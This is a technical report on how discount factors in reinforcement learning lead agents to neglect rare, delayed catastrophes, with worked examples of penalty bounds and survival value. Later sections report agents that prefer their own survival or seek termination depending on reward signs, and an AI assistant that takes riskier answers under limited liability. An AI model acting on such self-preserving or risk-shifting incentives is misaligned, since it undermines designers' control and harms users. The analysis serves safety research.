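# Discount factors in reinforcement learning and the neglect of rare catastrophic outcomes

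## How a reinforcement learning agent weighs the future

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most total reward. Engineers use the method for walking robots, game-playing programs, network control and training language models. In most of these systems, a later reward counts for less than the same reward now. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's weight by γ.

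With discounting, even a large loss adds little to the total if it lies far enough in the future, so the behaviour with the best score can include a small chance of a late catastrophe that the system's designers would have wanted to prevent. An agent may also behave this way because it never encountered the catastrophe in training, and a fix for one problem may do nothing for the other.

### The decision process

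The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study of MDPs arose from a question about replacing equipment (Pitis, 2019, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next (the transitions), and the rewards for those moves. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

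In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case a person has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3.

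A policy is a rule that fixes, for every state, how likely the agent is to take each action. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game, that finishes in a terminal state; other tasks, like the robot's, simply go on. The return is the sum of the rewards that one run collects, with the discount applied:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₃ is the reward three steps later. Because outcomes are partly random, the same policy can produce many different returns. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. An agent that ranks policies by this average alone is risk-neutral. It treats a certain loss of 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 as equally bad if both losses would occur at the same time.

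Any return equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. Taking averages on both sides yields the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state s to the values of the states s′ that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The policy π gives the probability of each action a, the transition probabilities p give the probability of each next state and reward r, and the bracket adds that reward to the discounted value of the next state. To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions with the action that maximizes the rest of the expression. This turns a problem about an endless future into a set of equations about single steps.

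Sutton and Barto leave most of the robot's numbers open, so this example assumes that a search brings 2 cans and waiting brings half a can on average. Searching drains a high battery to low one time in five and runs a low battery flat one time in five. Searching on a low battery then earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average, while recharging earns nothing at once but is certain to restore the battery. With γ at 0.5, the Bellman equation gives searching on a low battery a value of 2.29 and recharging 1.86. With γ at 0.9, recharging has the higher value, 15.25 against 15.03. The two values are equal at γ = 5/7, about 0.71. Over a long working life, recharging earns more, at 1.67 per step against 1.5. But even with perfect knowledge of the battery, a robot with γ below 0.71 will repeatedly run it flat for the sake of the next few cans.

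### Discount factor and effective horizon

A reward k steps away has the weight γᵏ. Values of γ that look close together differ enormously at long range:

| Steps away | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0066 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.000043 | 0.37 |

The usual summary of γ is the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The formula is the sum of the discount weights over an infinite future. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values a reward of 1 at every step forever as much as 100 undiscounted steps of that reward. The effective horizon is a time scale rather than a cutoff, since a reward at that distance still keeps a little over a third of its weight, as the table shows. Rewards well past it keep very little. William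 Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), describe γ as establishing a horizon and the agent as neglecting rewards far beyond it.

Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps hold 99 per cent of the weight, and all later steps together hold the remaining 1 per cent, however long the task lasts.

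The effective horizon in real time depends on the length of a step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes a system that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, which looks ahead about 2 seconds. Marcus Hutter points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so no single value of γ is safe for all purposes.

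Raising the discount factor γ a little can also make an agent less careful. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a left and a right branch. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². The gain and loss would cancel without discounting, but because the loss comes one step later, the branch has a positive value for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, with a peak of 12.5 at γ = 0.5. The agent goes right for intermediate values of γ and left for very small and very large ones. When γ is very small, the agent gives the 50 too little weight to go right. As γ rises, the gain becomes large enough to attract the agent, and with a further rise the loss counts almost as much as the gain.

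### Why practitioners discount

The simplest reason to discount is to keep total reward finite. In a task that never ends, a good policy and a mediocre one can both earn infinite total reward, so the two can't be ranked by their totals. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, every return is finite. Tasks whose episodes always end don't need discounting for this purpose, so they can use γ = 1.

Another reason to discount is that it helps algorithms converge. Many algorithms start with a guess at the value function and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to it. When γ is below 1, this update is a contraction, meaning that each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this gives strong convergence guarantees.

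Discounting also reduces noise. The rewards that follow an action also depend on the actions before and after it, and the longer the stretch of time, the harder it is to tell what the action contributed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat γ purely as a way to reduce this variance. They wanted to maximise the undiscounted total reward, and accepted some bias in exchange for steadier learning. Their best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.99 and 0.995 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

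The walking robot acted every hundredth of a second, so those settings correspond to an effective horizon of 1 to 2 seconds, in episodes that could last 20. The short horizon did no visible harm, and the robot learned a fast and stable gait. Schulman and colleagues also state that the bias stays small as long as the effect of an action on later rewards fades within about 1/(1−γ) steps. This condition is plausible for walking, where a bad step soon leads to a fall, but it fails for an action whose one important consequence comes much later.

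These reasons are all mathematical or engineering ones, and none implies that harm matters less because it comes later. Pitis writes that people have historically used a constant discount for practical reasons, and that nobody has shown it to be a suitable general model of human preferences. One interpretation does give γ a real-world meaning by treating 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, but it justifies a given γ only where the real chance of ending is about 1−γ.

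### Disaster, neglect and three explanations

In this report, a disaster is a very large loss, often one that ends the run or can't be undone. An agent neglects disaster when it accepts a risk of one that its designers, weighing all times equally, would make sacrifices to avoid. The standard is therefore the designers' own judgement without discounting, not the score the agent is trained on.

Suppose an agent can take a precaution that reduces its reward by 5 now. Without the precaution, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will lose 10,000 in reward 500 steps later. The expected loss is 10, so designers who weigh rewards equally regardless of when they arrive would want the agent to take the precaution. If a trained agent skips it, there are three possible explanations, and an observer can't tell from this behavior alone which is correct.

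Skipping may be the best policy under the agent's objective. With γ = 0.99, a loss 500 steps away keeps a weight of 0.0066, so the average loss of 10 counts for less than 0.07, against a cost of 5. An agent that knew every probability exactly would still skip. The fault lies in the specification, the designers' formal statement of what they want, which includes the discount factor as well as the rewards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term specification gaming for misalignment that stems from a flawed specification. Bista likewise says that poorly designed rewards can make behaviour mathematically optimal but wrong in practice.

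The agent may also fail to learn the precaution even when it is the best policy under the objective. With γ at 0.9999, the same loss keeps 95 per cent of its weight, so the average loss counts for about 9.5, more than the 5 saved by skipping the precaution. But an agent that has skipped the precaution 300 times still has roughly a three in four chance of never having met the loss, in which case it has experienced only 300 savings of 5. Sutton and Barto point out that the average of an agent's observed returns is sure to approach the true value only as the number of visits grows without limit, and 300 visits are few for an event this rare.

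This second explanation resembles a well-known failure demonstrated in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in which a video game agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before. Missing a rare loss is a simpler failure because it requires only a mistaken estimate, not a mistaken goal. In both cases, rewriting the reward would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the training data never separated the right behaviour from the wrong one.

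The remaining possibility is that the risk is worth taking under the designers' own costs. If the precaution cost 15 instead of 5, it would cost more than the average loss of 10 even without discounting, and an agent that skipped it would be doing what risk-neutral designers want. People might blame the agent if the rare loss occurred, but the agent would not have neglected it. Designers who fear one loss of 10,000 more than a thousand losses of 10 could still want the precaution, but they would be objecting to the use of averages, whatever the value of γ.

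One can tell the explanations apart by calculating the best policy twice with the true probabilities, first under the agent's training objective and then with γ = 1 and outcomes valued as the designers actually value them. If the second calculation favours skipping the precaution, nothing needs correcting. If only the second favours taking it, the objective is at fault. If both favour taking it and the agent still skips it, the learning is at fault. Nobody can do these calculations exactly for large problems, but giving the agent more experience of the loss provides a useful hint. An agent that lacked data should become more cautious, whereas one with an unsuitable objective will keep skipping the precaution even with better estimates.

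The two faults can also occur together, as Bengio and colleagues note about wrongly specified and wrongly learned goals in general. An agent with γ = 0.99 that has never encountered the loss has both faults. Showing it a thousand simulated disasters would correct its estimate of the danger but would not change its behaviour. Raising γ to 0.9999 without the simulated disasters would probably not change its behaviour either.

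## How geometric discounting shrinks a delayed disaster

Discounting with a constant γ is called geometric, or exponential, because the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on form a geometric sequence. For a risk-neutral agent, this weighting gives a simple rule for which precautions are worth taking.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a precaution costs c now and removes a danger completely. Without it, a loss of L follows with probability p after T steps. The rest of the agent's future is the same either way and cancels out of the comparison. Taking the precaution lowers the expected return by c, and skipping it lowers the expected return by p·γᵀ·L. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the precaution only if

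c < p · γᵀ · L

If the precaution merely reduces the danger, p stands for the reduction in probability.

The earlier precaution reduces reward by 5 and prevents a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 after 500 steps. Discounting shrinks the expected loss of 10 to about 0.07 at γ = 0.99, but only to about 6.1 at γ = 0.999, so the agent skips the precaution at 0.99 and takes it at 0.999. The switch comes at γ ≈ 0.9986, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 720 steps. At γ = 0.998, the effective horizon equals the 500-step delay, but the agent still skips the precaution because the discounted loss is only about 3.7.

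Geometric discounting multiplies the probability of a loss by a factor that shrinks with delay, so a risk-neutral agent treats a delayed disaster the same as a less likely immediate one. At γ = 0.99, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in 500 steps affects the decision as much as a 1 in 152,000 chance of the same disaster now. For the agent to give up 5 units of reward to avoid the disaster, the probability would have to rise to about 1 in 13, or the loss to about 761,000. The agent would also give up the 5 units if the disaster were at most 68 steps away.

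Discounting also caps the total of losses that never stop. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives a robotics example in which the steps to a goal incur losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total, while circling incurs a loss of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total loss from circling is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 10, while the total for the route to the goal is 11.4, so the optimal policy circles forever. The robot heads for the goal only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.916.

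### The point of no return

The delay T runs from the decision to the disaster. Whether an agent neglects a distant disaster depends on how long the precaution remains available.

Suppose the precaution in the running example still works, and still reduces reward by 5, until one step before the loss. An agent with γ = 0.99 skips it at first because waiting also shrinks the weight of that reduction. Viewed from the start, taking the precaution after 499 steps lowers the expected discounted return by 0.033, while never taking it lowers the return by 0.066, so the best plan is to wait and then take it. At the last opportunity, the agent takes the precaution because giving up 5 in reward is better than an expected loss of 9.9. Discounting delays the precaution but doesn't prevent it. The designers lose nothing from the delay, and they may gain if signs in the meantime reveal whether the danger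 is real.

Whether the agent takes the precaution therefore depends on the failure delay, the number of steps between the point of no return and the disaster. In the running example, the precaution works only if taken now, so the failure delay is the full 500 steps. If the delay were 68 steps or fewer, the agent would act in time even if the disaster were 10,000 steps away.

This depends on the price staying the same. If the price of the precaution rises by half a per cent per step, the discount still shrinks it faster than it grows, so the agent still prefers to wait. By the last opportunity the price has reached about 60, far more than the expected loss of 9.9, so the agent never pays, even though the designers would gladly have paid 5 at the start.

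Postponing also works only for an agent that keeps to its plan. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential (geometric) discounting is the only rule based purely on delay from the present under which an agent never reverses its plans. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites this result. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), an agent that always counts only the next two steps plans to make a turn later, then puts it off again at the next step. This results in the worst possible behaviour. A geometric discounter with an equally short horizon may care too little about the future, but it doesn't procrastinate in this way.

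Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, illustrate the point of no return with a car approaching a pedestrian. One car is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. They call its state irrecoverable, although it has not hit anyone yet. A car further back can still stop. The failure delay can't be longer than the time a car needs to stop. If that takes 3 seconds and the agent makes ten decisions per second, the failure delay is at most 30 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the collision keeps at least 74 per cent of its weight. This bound is the same whether the pedestrian first came into view 50 metres or a kilometre away.

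In other settings the delay before failure is long, and the point of no return is hard to recognise. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) models this with a small grid world called Life-Gate. Once the agent enters a region of dead-end states, it will reach a "death gate" whatever it does, but only after a random number of steps. The states just outside the region may offer the last chance to avoid that outcome, and nothing bad has happened there yet.

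### How large a penalty would have to be

The designers set the loss L in the reward, so the obvious remedy is to increase it. Thomas and colleagues derive how large it must be when the designers know little about the task beyond the range of its ordinary rewards, from r_min to r_max. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that every irrecoverable state leads to disaster within H steps. After the disaster, the agent is stuck and receives −C at every step forever.

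An unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps before the penalties begin. Its return is therefore at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid disaster forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, for a return of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to have the higher value if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

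C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) at the moment of disaster has the same effect on the discounted return as a penalty of C at every step from then on.

| Failure delay H | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Equivalent single payment, γ = 0.99 | C per step, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 0.65 |
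| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 1.7 |

For a car that can brake within a few seconds, a modest penalty is enough. Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 in their experiments, where discounting hardly matters. With the same γ and a failure delay of 1,000 steps, the bound sets the penalty at 23,000 times the best ordinary reward for every step after the disaster. The bound is cautious because it compares the highest possible return from unsafe behavior with the lowest possible return from safe behavior, and a smaller penalty would be enough in many tasks.

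*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general theorem and also identifies a case in which the exponential growth is unavoidable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, so the agent passes the point of no return when it leaves the kernel. If every path outside the kernel ends in failure within a time T_f, there is a finite threshold for the penalty. With any penalty above that threshold, however large, the optimal policy never leaves the kernel and earns as much as any safe policy can.

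In continuous time, for a single payment at the moment of failure, the threshold is

(R·τ − V_min) · e^(T_f/τ) − R·τ

Here τ is the discounting time scale, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ), so τ is about 99.5 steps at γ = 0.99. R is the highest reward per unit of time available after the point of no return, and V_min is the lowest value that any state in the kernel has under the best safe policy. The exponential factor corresponds to 1/γᴴ in the bound for the car. For a failure delay of 500 steps at γ = 0.99, both equal about 152.

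Massiani and colleagues apply the formula to a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near end instead, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then hits the floor and breaks. The formula gives the exact minimum penalty in this case. With a smaller one, a robot standing at the edge does better by driving off. If crossing the shelf takes 5 time units and τ is 1, a fall lasting 1 time unit requires a penalty of 4.4. The required penalty rises to 295 for a fall lasting 5 time units and about 43,900 for one lasting 10.

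A longer horizon lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the fall lasting 1 time unit, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then climbs slowly towards 6. The longer horizon also gives more weight to the penalty for crossing the shelf, which favors driving off.

Designers can shorten the delay instead of enlarging the penalty. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the one that comes first. Suppose that in the running example a warning sign appears 50 steps after the agent skips the precaution, in exactly those runs that will end in disaster. If the designers apply the penalty of 10,000 at that moment, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 is 6.05. This is more than the 5 the agent loses by taking the precaution, so it takes the precaution. This works without changing γ or the size of the penalty, but the designers must be able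 to recognise a doomed state before the disaster happens. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* shows that an agent can learn to recognise such states in Life-Gate. A separate value function for death was −1 throughout the dead-end region, apart from a few errors, and nowhere else.

Both proofs require the failure delay to be bounded. If a doomed system could run for any length of time before failing, every fixed penalty would be too small for some of its states.

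### Disasters that are only probable

Both proofs also rely on deterministic dynamics, in which an action either dooms the agent or doesn't. In the running example, skipping the precaution usually has no bad consequence at all. Rearranging the break-even rule shows what this does to the penalty, which must exceed

c / (p · γᵀ)

The required penalty grows in proportion to 1/p. At γ = 0.99 it is 761,000 for a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 761 million for a probability of 1 in a million. The bound for the car changes in the same way. If an unsafe action leads to disaster within H steps with probability q, and the alternative is perfectly safe, the derivation gives

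C > (r_max − r_min) / (q · γᴴ) − r_max

If rewards are between 0 and 1, failure comes after 500 steps, and the probability of disaster q is 1 in 1,000, the penalty C must be above 152,000 per step, compared with 151 when disaster is certain.

Real precautions are seldom perfectly safe, and their own risks can lead an agent to skip them however large the penalty for disaster. Suppose a precaution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster immediately, while skipping it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same disaster 500 steps later. Taking the precaution cuts the risk by a factor of 100. At γ = 0.99, however, discounting makes the later risk count as only 1 in 152,000. The agent therefore treats the precaution as more dangerous, and every increase in the penalty strengthens its preference for skipping it.

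The same condition appears in an extension to random dynamics that Thomas and colleagues sketch in an appendix. Their formula for the penalty divides by q·γᴴ − p, where p is now a ceiling on the risk of the safe action, and it makes sense only if this difference is positive. But they also use p as the dividing line between safe and unsafe actions, and q can't exceed it, so the difference is always negative. The argument can hold only if the safe action is far safer than the dividing line requires. When randomness means that no policy can rule out failure, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse at its task, and they suggest an explicit limit on risk instead.

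Some of the randomness can come from the agent. Many algorithms use entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied, which leaves every action with some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty then makes the policy completely safe, although a large enough one brings the probability of an unsafe action as close to zero as desired. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, an agent that always takes its most probable action is safe.

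A different approach is to look for a penalty that works whatever the ordinary rewards are. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy safe regardless of the task's rewards. "Safe" here means that the policy reaches unsafe states with the lowest probability possible, so the definition also covers random environments. Two properties of the environment give limits for this penalty. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that a run can take to finish. The controllability, written here as K, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of disaster. For tasks that always end and have no discounting, a penalty larger than

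(r_max − r_min) · D / K

is sufficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, runs of up to 500 steps and a K of 1 in 1,000, that comes to 500,000. Dividing by K has the same effect as the factor 1/p in the break-even rule. The length of the run enters only through multiplication by D, because without discounting there is no exponential growth to make up for.

Calculating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and takes the difference as its penalty. The method has no settings to tune, and it produced safe policies in high-dimensional simulated control tasks. However, it has no term for the failure delay. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, state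 values differ by at most 100 before any penalties enter them. In the table above, a failure delay of 500 steps needs a one-time penalty of 15,100, so the shortcut's penalty could start far too low for such a disaster.

### Why very large penalties disturb learning

The theorems describe an agent that has already found the optimal policy. An agent that is still learning has to estimate values from samples, usually with a neural network, and a penalty can be too large for it. Massiani and colleagues warn in *Safe Value Functions* that oversized penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, but designers can rarely calculate it.

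One difficulty is that a very large penalty can make values harder for the network to learn. The network usually adjusts its estimates in proportion to its errors, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that larger rewards produce larger errors, which can dominate a value function that has to serve many situations at once. In the running example with a penalty of 761,000, 999 out of 1,000 runs without the precaution contain no penalty. The remaining run produces an error more than 100,000 times as large as the precaution's cost of 5. Rescaling the rewards so that the penalty equals 1 also shrinks that cost to less than 0.00001, which is easily lost in the network's ordinary errors. A larger penalty also doesn't make the disaster appear in the data more often.

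The results of a driving study, *Vehicle-Dynamics-Aware Motion Planning for Pothole-Hazard Mitigation* (2026), fit this account. An agent trained in a single stage had more variable returns than one trained in two stages and levelled off at a lower return. The study attributes the difference to large penalties from rare events such as severe impacts and rear-end conflicts, which add noise to the updates. However, the study compared training schedules rather than penalties of different sizes, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

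Experiments with language models isolate the effect of rarity because the penalty immediately follows the answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a target a. A correct answer scored 1, declining scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −a/(1 − a). This penalty is 9 for a 90 per cent target and 999 for a 99.9 per cent target. Earlier attempts with the same rewards had failed, with models behaving almost identically whatever the target.

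He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation. If a group of answers has only two distinct rewards, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer leads to the same correction whether the penalty is 9 or 999. Most groups had no more than two distinct rewards. An engineer who raised the penalty would see little change in behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that the model was insensitive to the danger.

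Without the division, the penalty regained its effect, but questions with high targets could dominate the updates and destabilise training. The remedy was to scale down all the rewards for high targets by the same factor, more strongly as training went on. This doesn't change the best decision, which depends only on the ratio between the rewards. As the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions that the smaller model declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy still fell short of the required 90 per cent, and the penalty in these experiments never exceeded 9.

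Even when an agent can learn from a large penalty, it may still behave wrongly. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent had to steer past pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in contact with one. Raising the penalty to 5 and then to 10 did not make the agent keep a safe distance, but adding a reward term based on its distance to the pillars did. The experiment tested only those two higher values, and according to the paper, a very large penalty might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply increased the collision penalty for a robot that was supposed to press a button. An existing training method then produced policies that avoided the button altogether and earned almost no reward.

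## Opportunity cost and the value of surviving

The precaution in the running example reduces reward by 5 once. Many real precautions reduce it at every step, as when a robot walks slowly or a trading program keeps part of its money in reserve. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. The opportunity cost of caution is the extra reward that a bolder policy would have collected. A disaster that ends the run also has an opportunity cost, which is all the reward the agent would have earned afterward. Discounting affects the two very differently, because the reward for boldness arrives at once, while the reward lost to a fatal disaster is spread over the rest of the run.

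### A constant risk of ending the run

Suppose a safe policy earns r at every step forever. A risky policy earns r + Δ per step, but after each step there is a probability h, the hazard, that the run ends and the agent earns nothing more. Under the risky policy, a later reward arrives only if the run has lasted that long, so each step of delay multiplies its weight by γ(1 − h) instead of γ. The two values are

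V_safe = r / (1 − γ)

V_risky = (r + Δ) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

If r is positive, the risky policy has the higher value when

Δ/r > γh / (1 − γ)

With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step, a run under the risky policy lasts 1,000 steps on average. The table shows how many steps' worth of reward each policy yields after discounting, and how much extra reward per step makes the agent choose the risky one.

| γ | Safe policy, in steps | Risky policy, in steps | Extra reward needed |
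|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 9.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 1,000% |

At γ = 0.99, an agent will give up an endless future for 10 per cent more reward per step. Designers who want the system to run for 10,000 steps, and who value every step equally, would consider this a very bad trade. For them, the risky policy would have to earn ten times as much per step, or 900 per cent extra, to make up for lasting only a tenth as long. If the bonus is between 9.9 and 900 per cent, the agent therefore neglects the hazard, even if it knows the hazard exactly.

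The reason is clearer if we again read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* derives this reading from a known, constant hazard rate λ. The chance of surviving t steps is then e^(−λt), which equals γᵗ if γ = e^(−λ). A further 0.1 per cent hazard hardly matters to an agent that already discounts as if it faced a 1 per cent hazard at each step, since it shortens the expected life from 100 steps to 91.

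Economists sometimes defend discounting as an allowance for risk of this kind. Cowen (2007) argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* that we should count the risk directly rather than add a discount for time, because the risk may stop growing in the far future while the discount keeps compounding. In the example, h already includes all the risk.

### The cap on the value of survival

Now suppose the designers add a penalty L, which the agent receives one step later if the run ends. At each step the risky policy gains Δ. With probability h it loses the penalty and also the rest of the safe future, which is worth r/(1 − γ). The risky policy is better when

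Δ > γh · (L + r / (1 − γ))

The bracket contains everything the agent could lose. The designers can make L as large as they like, but discounting limits the other term, the value of surviving. At γ = 0.99, survival is worth at most 100 steps of ordinary reward, whether the system would have run for another thousand steps or another million.

If the designers want the end of the run to count as a loss of 10,000 steps of reward, they can make up the difference by setting the penalty L to 9,900r. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, this raises the bonus needed for the risky policy from 0.099r to 9.9r.

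This works because the run ends immediately. If it ends 500 steps after the fatal choice, discounting further shrinks the value of the lost future, from 100 steps of reward to about two-thirds of one step. Suppose the disaster in the running example also shuts down a system that would otherwise have earned 10 per step for another million steps. For the designers, the expected loss from skipping the precaution rises from 10 to 10,010. For an agent with γ = 0.99, it rises from 0.066 to 0.072, so the agent still won't give up 5 to prevent the disaster.

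A penalty also deters an agent only if the agent bears it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or draw on a budget, such as money or a user's patience. The run stops when the budget reaches zero, so the agent can't lose more than it has left. The paper calls this limited liability, and it resembles the position of shareholders in a company close to bankruptcy.

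In one example, an AI assistant can give a moderate answer, which has a 90 per cent chance of satisfying the user (+10) and a 10 per cent chance of leaving them dissatisfied (−20). It can also give a very detailed answer, which has a 95 per cent chance of satisfying the user and a 5 per cent chance of leaving them very dissatisfied (−100). The average reward is 7 for the moderate answer and 4.5 for the detailed one. But if the assistant has only 10 points of goodwill left and one answer to give, it can lose only 10 points from either bad outcome. The averages become 8 and 9, so the assistant chooses the detailed answer.

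Changing the −100 to −1,000 would not affect this choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers have to reward an alternative that can't produce the bad outcome. Here the assistant could ask the user for more detail, which always earns 1. The assistant would prefer to ask only if that reward exceeded 9.

An agent can also value survival too much. When many rounds remain and little goodwill is left, the same assistant keeps asking for more detail so that the user won't leave. It earns 1 per round, while a moderate answer would earn 7 on average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that over a long enough horizon, even a small gain in the chance of survival can outweigh the reward lost by being cautious. The hazard rule has the same property, since the bonus needed to justify the risky policy grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

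### When ending the run is attractive

The value of survival, r/(1 − γ), is negative when r is negative. This is common because designers often give the agent a small negative reward at each step to encourage it to finish quickly. With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, continuing forever has a value of −100, while ending the run without a penalty has a value of 0. Failing lets the agent avoid further negative rewards, so it is worse than continuing forever only if its penalty exceeds 100.

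Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which every move gives a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the start, an unsafe state is one move away, and the run ends when the agent reaches either. The total reward is −2 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the unsafe state, so under the optimal policy the agent goes to the unsafe state unless the reward for entering it is below −2. If the last move towards the goal sometimes fails, each new attempt adds another −1, which makes the unsafe state even more attractive.

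In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

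Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the task can end, the best policy may change, because the reward after termination remains zero. The choice of reward range therefore affects whether the agent prefers to survive, even if the designer never considered the value of ending a run.

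Designers can also encourage survival by giving the agent an extra reward b for every step the run continues. This has the same effect on its choices as a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for ending the run, so at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100. The bonus is less precise because it also encourages the agent to prolong a task it should finish, whereas a penalty can apply to the disaster alone.

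### The economists' case for discounting

The economists' argument from opportunity cost, unlike the engineering reasons for discounting, is about how much a later loss is worth. If it also applied to a reinforcement learning agent, the agent might be right to skip the precaution in the running example. Samida and Weisbach (2007), in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting*, set out the argument as it applies to public projects, such as limiting global warming, whose costs and benefits fall on different generations.

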